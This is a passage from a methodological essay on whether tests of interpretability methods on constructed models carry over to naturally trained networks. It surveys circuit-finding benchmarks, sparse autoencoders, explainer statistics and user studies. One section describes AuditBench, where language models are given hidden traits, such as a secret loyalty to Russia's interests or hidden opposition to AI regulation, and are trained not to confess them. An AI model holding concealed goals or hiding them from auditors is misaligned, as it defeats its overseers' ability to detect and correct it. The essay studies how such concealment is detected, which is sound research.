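Feature Ablation removes one piece of the prompt at a time. It ranked first even though this key, unlike the one for the birds, doesn't depend on removing anything. Integrated Gradients ranked last, probably because it moves in a straight line from one word's numerical code to another's, through points that don't correspond to any word. The explainers rank in the same order for both versions, but their scores are very different.

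Both versions respond reliably to the trigger, yet removing pieces of the prompt reveals strangely little in the first. Perhaps part of the word is enough to set off the response, so removing one piece at a time changes little, or perhaps other words also affect how strongly the model favours the Chinese character. The tester can be fairly sure that the trigger word causes the response in the version that lost most of its mathematical ability. But in the version that still works as a language model, a low score could mean that either the explainer or the answer key is wrong.

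## Do results on constructed networks hold for naturally trained ones?

Many explanation methods for language models return a circuit or a set of internal features instead of a feature attribution, and nobody knows the correct circuit or features for a naturally trained model. Networks trained to copy a program have a known circuit, so researchers can test their methods on those networks first.

Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching, which swaps activations as in the interchange interventions described earlier and measures how the output changes. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". Researchers can replace one attention head's activity with its activity on a similar sentence that should end with "John". If the network then favours "John", that head matters for the task.

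### One known circuit and four language models

Mueller and colleagues compared ten circuit-finding methods on sentences of this kind. Their constructed network uses a circuit they chose to complete the sentences. They scored each method on this network by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

They had no such key for GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so they measured how well a proposed circuit can stand in for the whole network:

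$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the network prefers the right name to the wrong one. $N$ is the intact network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit patched from the other sentence, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. If the preference for "Mary" is 4 in the intact network, −4 with everything patched, and 2 with only the circuit left unpatched, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

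A method can propose circuits of any size, so two summary scores cover all sizes, with $k$ as the share of connections that the circuit keeps:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that favour the wrong answer. A CMD (circuit-model distance) of 0 means the circuits behave just like the whole network.

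Exact patching tests connections one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much faster, and some versions add Integrated Gradients. The replacement activity can come from the other sentence, an average, or learned values. Information flow routes don't use patching and keep a connection if one part's output resembles the next part's input.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen, CMD | Gemma, CMD | Llama, CMD |
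|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, other sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
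| Whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Whole components, Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Integrated Gradients on activations scores best on the known circuit. It is also best or joint best on Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and within 0.01 of the best on GPT-2, so the constructed network would have been a good guide for picking a single method. The ranking of the other methods carries over much less reliably. The next table gives Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, between the known-circuit column and each language model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the CPR scores, which cover fewer methods.

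| Compared with the known circuit | Tau by CMD | Tau by CPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Qwen | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gemma | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The method rankings on the four language models are much closer to one another than to the ranking on the known circuit. For the seven methods with a CMD score on every model, tau is at least 0.82 between any two language models, and the rankings on Qwen and Gemma are identical. Tau between the known circuit and the language models is only 0.37 to 0.49. The contrast is weaker for CPR, which has scores for six methods on every model. Tau is 0.28 to 0.87 between pairs of language models and 0.20 to 0.60 between the known circuit and the language models.

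The gap can't be attributed to the constructed network alone, because the measure changes along with the model. CMD patches everything outside the circuit with activity from the other sentence, which favours methods that patch in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues expected. AUROC does not favour them. Of the three plain versions of attribution patching, the one that uses the other sentence comes last on the known circuit and first on every language model. The table reports only AUROC for the constructed network, and a CMD score would be needed to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the model.

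The known-circuit ranking is also unreliable in itself. Seven of the ten methods score between 0.71 and 0.81. Random scores should average an AUROC of 0.5, but their measured AUROC was 0.44, so chance alone can move a result by 0.06, more than half the width of that range.

Some of the larger gaps look meaningful. Methods that select whole components do poorly on the known circuit and on all four language models, so that failure carries over. Success on the known circuit doesn't always carry over. There, information flow routes tie with Integrated Gradients on inputs, but on Gemma and Llama they do worse than random scores.

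Exact patching does best on GPT-2 but worse than guessing on the network with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss the combined effect of removing many. Combined effects don't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how well the method ranks single connections. If this network was trained like others of its kind, swapping any one part outside the circuit should barely change the output, and exact patching should do well. Too few examples therefore seems the more likely reason, and the low score may not reflect a weakness in the method.

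One constructed network and one task are too few to show how much of the disagreement is peculiar to that network. Later work hasn't added to the evidence. Three teams entered eight new circuit-finding methods in the shared task reported by Arad and colleagues, but none of these methods has a score on the known circuit. Combining the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between data samples. Improvements over the best earlier methods were at most 0.01 by CMD, but clearer by CPR.

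The shared task also shows that a method's results can differ greatly between natural models. One entry, which patches paths through the network, has a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Exact patching has nearly the same pattern. When all ten original methods are included, tau between GPT-2 and Qwen falls from 0.82 to 0.41, mostly because of exact patching.

### Agents that explain what each part does

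Finding a circuit does not show what its parts do. Khan and colleagues had language-model agents work out the parts' roles in networks trained to copy programs, so the agents' answers could be checked against the programs. Each agent inspects a component's activity, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the proposal fails, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It then assigns the component one of five labels, describes its role in words, and works out what the whole network computes. Two language models graded each description, and only the lower grade counted.

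The researchers then tried three of the four agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. People graded the agents' descriptions.

| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description score | Correct tasks | Llama circuit: correct, partly correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1, 2, 7 |
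| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, since 72 of the 163 components have the same label and an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. Gemini's descriptions were as good as Claude's on the constructed networks, but far worse on the Llama circuit. With half credit for partly correct answers, Claude scored 0.90 there, GPT-5.4 0.75 and Gemini 0.20.

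Khan and colleagues traced many of Gemini's errors to evidence from the logit lens, a tool that converts activity in a middle layer into the words the network would favour if it stopped there. Some components in the Llama circuit seem important in the logit lens but have little causal effect, and Gemini treated them as important. The circuit also has backup routes that take over from one another. Small, tidy circuits give an agent few chances to make these mistakes, so a test on them can miss the weakness that matters most on a natural model.

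Ten components are too few to establish a new ranking, and the researchers worked out the reference roles for the Llama circuit themselves by intervening on its parts. They caution that their constructed circuits are smaller, more structured and more algorithmic than many in natural models. They still had good reason to use constructed circuits, because an agent may remember what published papers say about a famous natural circuit, and this would look like skill. For the same reason, they left out two constructed networks that do the Mary-and-John task.

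### Sparse autoencoders and invented features

Other explainers look for the features that a network uses internally. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activity at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one concept.

Mueller and colleagues tested such features by proposing an algorithm for a task and looking for the features that hold one of its variables. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 + 47 does not. If the features hold the carried digit, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32 instead of 42.

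On easy science questions with Gemma, patching the autoencoder features thought to hold the answer had the predicted effect in 70% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for individual neurons and 88% for directions trained to match the researchers' proposed algorithm. On addition, no set of selected features exceeded 44% on Gemma, even in its best layer. But the algorithm is a guess about how the network works, so Gemma may not carry the one in the way the researchers assumed.

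Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, remove that doubt by inventing the features. Their data imitate the activity of a language model:

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384}c_i\,d_i+b$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $c_i$ is its strength (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. The activity has only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Some features tend to occur together, and many form trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The autoencoder gets only the activity $a$, and the tester checks how many directions it recovers.

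No autoencoder recovered all the features. The best detected individual features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the right labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Autoencoders are based on the assumption that concepts are directions that add up, which is true by construction in this benchmark, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model.

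This is a better version of the usual argument from easy cases to hard ones, because the data satisfy the assumption the method relies on. It still requires the invented data to be no harder than real activity in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features overlap and correlate. If they set any of these values too high, an autoencoder could fail their test but do better on a real model.

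The researchers have some evidence that their constructed data resembles real language models. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first part of the dictionary must be able to rebuild the activity by itself, recovered the features best but rebuilt the activity poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose directions one after another, rebuilt the activity well but recovered the features poorly. Both patterns match earlier results on language models, as do three others. The researchers conclude that performance on their data transfers to real models, and they have more support for this than most constructed tests do. But they knew these patterns in advance, and they included correlations and trees because earlier work had found that both cause problems for autoencoders. Correctly predicting something not yet observed in a language model would be stronger evidence.

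Other researchers using the same data found that a different design did best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how closely the learned directions match the true ones and ranked Matryoshka last of four designs, with scores of 0.309 when 20 directions were active at a time and 0.375 when 100 were. A simpler design called TopK came first, with 0.644 and 0.825. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. The ranking did not hold under these changes even on one synthetic dataset, so there is little basis for applying it to language models.

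*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the synthetic data to check the proxy scores by which researchers compare autoencoders on real models. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much bias disappears from a classifier when the tester switches off the features associated with the bias. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the tester switched off 500 features instead of the standard 10, the score's rank correlation with true quality was −0.64.

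The fault also appeared on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained four autoencoders on it, and with 500 features switched off, their scores fell as training went on, as if training made them worse. This is one of the clearer cases of a synthetic failure matching behaviour on a language model.

A related proxy, Targeted Probe Perturbation, also fell during training on Gemma at the same setting, but on the synthetic data its correlation was +0.60 with one measure of true quality and −0.49 with another. The correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal also depended on the details of the synthetic model, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants at the standard setting. Chanin adds that even the proxies that passed could be wrong on language models, where there is no ground truth to compare them with.

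### Traits planted in language models

Researchers can also train a trait into an ordinary language model of realistic size and check whether explanation methods reveal it. They know what the trait is but not how the network produces it, so they test whether a method leads someone to the trait.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They taught each trait with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) or KTO, which also penalises bad ones. This gave 56 models. An investigating agent could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the trait.

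The table shows how much five tools that use a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, changed the agent's average success rate.

| Training against confession | Trait taught by documents | Trait taught by conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points | within 1 point of zero |
| KTO | −3.5 points | −3.8 points |

The same tools helped or did harm depending on how the researchers had trained the model. One agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without help and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but that model came from the easiest group, which was taught by documents and then fine-tuned. A benchmark made only of such models would have overstated how much the tools help. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of training best represents future models, and they advise testing on models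 trained in many different ways.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to think that planted traits are generally too easy to find. The researchers ran models from before and after the training that planted the traits on 10,000 ordinary, unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions. When they translated the average differences into words, those for a model trained on false facts about baking gave words like "culinary". Adding the difference to that model's activations made it write recipes when asked for a joke.

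An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the network can lower its error by favouring baking-related text in every context. When they removed the average difference from the model's activity, its predictions got worse on the training documents and, for two of three models, better on ordinary text. They propose mixing unrelated text into the training data. When the training data contained equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, though some models also learned the false facts less well.

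Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. They planted three harmless traits in two small language models using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracle clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and left it about the same in four.

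The training method still made a large difference when the strength of the trait was held roughly constant, and the order of the methods rarely carried over from one trait or base model to another. The hardest models to read were "students" that had learned a trait from the ordinary-looking answers of another trained model. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3% on students and 41.1% on directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a trait may be visible partly because of the odd style of the usual training data, which students never see.

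Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, raise the opposite concern, that planting a trait can damage the model and make the trait harder to find. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens revealed more about the trait in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In some of these models, mixing in chat data had made the model worse at conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then averaging the model's weights with the original's.

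This concern applies to tests with decision trees. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow a preset decision tree, for instance when deciding whether to buy a car, so the tester knows which features matter. The paper accepts some loss of realism but argues, as others do, that failures in such a favourable setting are still informative.

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on pairs of answers, keeping the same trees. The original models had learned to reply with a single "yes" or "no", and some gave no reasons even when asked. Retraining restored much of the lost ability, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most. This is a correlation for one of the nine tools tested. But if damage from the original training was hiding the tree, the setting was less favourable than it seemed, and some of the failures may not carry over to undamaged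 models.

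## What experiment would settle the question?

In most comparisons between white-box models and networks, the task, the measure or the answer key changed along with the model. A better experiment would keep the task fixed and change the model in small steps. It also needs claims that could turn out to be false, one for each kind of transfer:

- An explainer's error on white-box models predicts its error on networks to within a stated margin. This fails if errors on new networks fall outside the margin more often than the tester allowed for.
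- White-box tests identify the better explainers for networks. This fails if choosing explainers by their past record works just as well.
- An explainer that fails on a white-box model for a known reason also fails on networks where that reason applies. This fails if a network has the troublesome property and the explainer is accurate anyway.

An experiment can test these claims for a type of network that the tester describes in advance, such as small ReLU networks trained on tabular data, but it cannot establish them for every possible network.

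### One function, five models

Suppose a bank asks eight yes-or-no questions, so there are only 256 possible applicants. The score is 3A + 2B + C, where A is 1 for a steady income, B is 1 for a clean repayment record and C is 1 for a long-standing address. The other five answers make no difference. The tester builds five models of this score:

- a decision tree with eight leaves that asks about A, B and C in turn
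- an additive model with weights of 3, 2 and 1
- a network with hand-set weights
- a network trained on the tree's scores until it reproduces all 256
- a network trained in the usual way on simulated loan records that follow the same rule, with some noise.

The first four models agree on the score of every possible applicant. The freely trained network may have learned something slightly different, but the tester can list its output for all 256 applicants. From that list, the tester can calculate exact Shapley values or see how the score changes when an applicant gives the opposite answer to one question. So the tester can establish ground truth even for an opaque network, if it has few enough inputs and the test concerns its outputs rather than its intermediate steps.

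Explanation methods measure different things, so the tester has to choose one quantity for all of them before scoring, such as the effect of changing a single answer. The ranking then applies only to that quantity.

All the explainers must also explain the same output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets this rule when comparing explainers on a logistic regression and a small network. It treats only the rankings as comparable between the two models, because it regards their outputs as on different scales. If the models' scores are matched, the tester can also compare the sizes of the errors.

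The experiment needs models that match on more than their decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations from models that predicted the same class for the same case. Across 24 datasets, the average rank correlation between explanations was 0.68 for two tree-based models and 0.42 for a tree-based model and a logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation, but these models agreed only on the class, not on the score that SHAP explains.

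Training a network on the tree's scores controls its outputs for the 256 applicants, but not how it computes them or what it outputs for impossible inputs such as half a steady income. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) describes the reverse case, a tree that mimics a network's outputs but works in a completely different way. The original tree's decision path is therefore not a valid answer key for how the network imitating it works.

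Even so, matching the models narrows the possible causes of a difference. An explainer that queries the models only on possible applicants gives both the same explanations, apart from sampling error. Integrated Gradients can explain them differently only if their outputs differ on impossible inputs, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves the same for a variant of the method.

### Changing one property at a time

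The closest existing experiment is by Matuszek and colleagues, who built four detectors for the same molecular motif. The one that Integrated Gradients explained wrongly differed from the original in both depth and redundancy, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. In another test they isolated one property, the sharpness of decision boundaries, which they suspected was making GNNExplainer and PGExplainer fail. They made the boundaries more gradual by replacing products of signals with the smallest signal. Both explainers still failed on the motif tested, even after more than 11,000 settings of GNNExplainer, which counts against sharpness as the main cause there.

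In the loan example, the tester could make four separate changes:

| Property | Change | What stays the same | Explainers that could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | The score jumps halfway between "no" and "yes" instead of rising in a straight line | The scores of all 256 applicants | The plain gradient, and others that use values between 0 and 1 |
| Interactions | Applicants with both A and B get 2 extra points | The separate effects of A, B and C | All, and the right answer changes too |
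| Depth | Two extra layers mix the signals for A and B and separate them again | Every output | Those with their own rules for passing credit back through layers |
| Redundancy | Two neurons each carry half of A's signal | Every output | Those that switch off one neuron at a time |

The change in depth can reverse an explanation's ranking of the features without changing the function the network computes. One extra layer computes A + B and B, and the next subtracts B from the sum to recover A. For an applicant with both features, the gradient and the Shapley values are still 3 for A and 2 for B. The rule that passes relevance back in proportion to positive contributions also gave 3 and 2 before the change, but it now sends A's 3 points to the neuron for A + B, which splits them equally between the two features. A therefore gets 1.5 and B gets 3.5.

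Before testing each new model, the tester should write down a predicted error, with a range, for every explainer. For the plain gradient on the freely trained network, the tester would measure how abruptly the network's score changes between 0 and 1, then base the prediction on the gradient's errors on hand-set networks with similar steps. If the prediction is wrong, steepness doesn't fully explain the gradient's errors, which an average score would not reveal.

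### How many explainers and how many networks?

With five explainers, a white-box test's predicted ranking must match the ranking on the network perfectly, or reverse it perfectly, to be significant at the usual level of 0.05. Five explainers can be ranked in 120 ways, so the test would predict the exact ranking by chance once in 120 tries. If one neighbouring pair is swapped, Kendall's tau is still 0.8, but five of the 120 rankings are at least that close to the prediction and five are at least that close to its reverse, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. With ten explainers, the two rankings can disagree on 11 of the 45 pairs (a tau of 0.51) and the result is still significant at p = 0.047.

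Chance is a weak baseline, because some explainers may do well almost everywhere. A fairer baseline ranks explainers by their average rank in earlier studies. For each new function, the tester checks whether the white-box ranking or this baseline is closer to the ranking on the networks. If the white-box ranking is closer for 15 of 20 functions, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.041, compared with p = 0.115 if it is closer for 14.

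Explaining more inputs is a poor substitute for more networks. Suppose the tester explains 1,000 inputs on each of 20 networks, and the errors on inputs to the same network have a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent observations that would be equally informative about the average error is

$$\frac{20\times1000}{1+999\times0.2}\approx100$$

Ten times as many inputs per network would still leave it at about 100. Twenty networks trained on one function also show only what happens with that function, so the tester needs many functions and several networks for each. Suppose the white-box ranking's advantage over the baseline, measured in tau, has a standard deviation of 0.3 across functions. The tester would then need about 20 functions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.2, and more than 70 to detect an average advantage of 0.1 with the same probability.

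Thackshanaramana's study makes 93,510 comparisons, but they come from only 24 datasets, and its main analysis rightly allows for differences between datasets. In a smaller comparison that included neural networks, the average rank correlation was 0.55 between two networks and 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model. Since networks can differ from each other almost as much as from a tree-based model, a test with only one network is weak evidence about networks in general. In another test, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so these may have been copies of one model, which would add nothing to the sample.

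### The networks that nobody can check this way

Listing a network's output for every possible input soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs, 30 give about a billion, and an ordinary photograph for an image network has about 50,000 pixels. The experiment could therefore show that results transfer to small networks, but applying that finding to large ones would still be extrapolation. This is the main objection to the approach, and a version of Akhavan Rahnama's point that a model with a readable ground truth isn't a black box.

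To know that a result carries over from a model system to a target, a researcher seems to need so much information about the target that the model system becomes unnecessary. Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of smaller school classes, which may help more when teachers are better. A researcher can adjust a trial's result for the quality of teachers somewhere else, but the adjustment works only if teacher quality has the same influence there. Checking this may require measuring the effect of class size there directly.

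Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out formal conditions for carrying results over. They complain that researchers usually list threats to a generalisation without stating the assumptions that would justify it. Their simplest example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, a researcher can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages. For explainers, the same formula is

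$$E^*[\text{error}]=\sum_z E[\text{error}\mid z]\,P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is a property of the input (such as whether its features interact), $E$ is the average error on white-box models, and $P^*$ describes the opaque network. Suppose an explainer's average error is 0.1 without interactions and 0.5 with them. If 20% of the white-box inputs involve interactions, the overall error is 0.18. If 60% of the network's inputs involve them, the formula predicts an error of 0.34. The tester can estimate the network's share without ground truth by changing features separately and together.

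The formula assumes that $z$ captures every difference that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail by replacing age with language skills, which are related to age but don't affect how people respond to treatment. New Yorkers with a given skill level may be older than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so the results for each level can't be applied from one city to the other. Depth could mislead a tester in the same way. If the deep white-box models have steep steps and the deep trained networks are smooth, errors sorted by depth will give the wrong prediction. Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. If all of them might differ, we can't infer anything about the target from the experiment.

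The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a partial way out of the circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains it using aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. Testing it on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared individual steps in how each species processes it. Mice were very good at making it harmless at a late stage, while rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better model for humans. The researchers didn't need to trace the whole process in humans, only the stages where a difference was likely to matter.

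Khosrowi doubts that this helps much in predicting the effects of a new policy, because researchers usually have only observational data from the place where they want to introduce it. People testing an explainer, by contrast, can run it on the opaque network as often as they like and alter the network at will, so they can check for particular causes of failure. The random-vector test by Sixt and colleagues exposed a fault in PatternAttribution without a correct heat map for comparison, and running KernelSHAP twice with different samples can reveal unreliable estimates. Such checks make it easier to show that a failure on a white-box model carries over to the opaque network than that a success does, because ruling out one known fault doesn't rule out the others.

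### Agreement between explainers

Another reply to the objection is that if several independent methods give the same explanation, it is probably right. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) turns this into formal requirements. Explainers with the same goal should agree about the same case and give different explanations for clearly different cases. Each explainer by itself must also give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. If explanations didn't have to differ, explainers that gave every case the same explanation would pass.

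Schuster and Boge accept that explainers can meet these requirements and still be wrong. Agreement between explainers is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features off, so a network's odd behaviour on altered inputs can mislead both. Disagreement is also common, though it doesn't always mean that an explainer is wrong. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one large comparison of six methods found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

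Schuster and Boge leave open how strongly meeting their requirements correlates with being correct. The five loan models could help answer this, since the tester could check whether explanations are closer to the known answer when the explainers agree. If they are not, there is little reason to rely on agreement where the answer is unknown.

### Does a more correct explanation help people?

The remaining reply is to judge explainers by whether they help people find real faults. This measures usefulness instead of faithfulness, and the link between the two is less certain than it may seem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested that link in a study with 200 people.

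Participants saw wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI put curves with a hidden peak in one class and curves with a hidden valley in the other. A heat map showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley. One group saw the map in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, of which guessing would get half right.

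| Overlap with the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 85% to 70% overlap was statistically significant, but the drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Baer and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, but scores in the 100% group varied more than expected, which raised the detectable difference for this comparison to about 10 points. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between a very good explainer and a perfect one.

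Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold, because reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% did little further harm. But people in the 70% group already averaged only 4.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so the test that ruled out a further drop of 10 points was almost bound to succeed. It is safer to conclude that an explanation can be 70% correct by a reasonable measure and still be nearly useless.

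Even a correct map was not enough for everyone. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Asking people whether they understand cannot replace testing them, since in the 70% group, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

The study used no real model or explainer, and it made explanations worse only by shifting the map. Every group got a map, so the results don't show whether a misplaced one is useless or misleading. The earlier studies with real explainers that Baer and colleagues review found no clear link between measures of correctness and people's performance. But those studies used images, where people can often work out the answer by looking at the picture. User studies of any kind are fairly uncommon. Elangovan and Ting cite a review of 606 papers on explanation methods,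 only one in five of which included a user study.

Researchers could test transfer by giving people networks with faults and counting how many faults they find with each explainer. The first tests could use planted shortcuts, but faults that arose in ordinary training would be better evidence. Researchers could confirm such a fault by correcting the training data, retraining the network and checking that the errors disappear, without understanding the rest of the network. One group should get no explanations, and another should get explanations of a different network. If the second group does as well as people with the right explanations, any benefit from the heat maps comes only from making people look more closely at the picture. If explainers with better white-box scores help people find more faults, the scores are useful for choosing an explainer, even though nobody has checked whether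 the explanations are correct.
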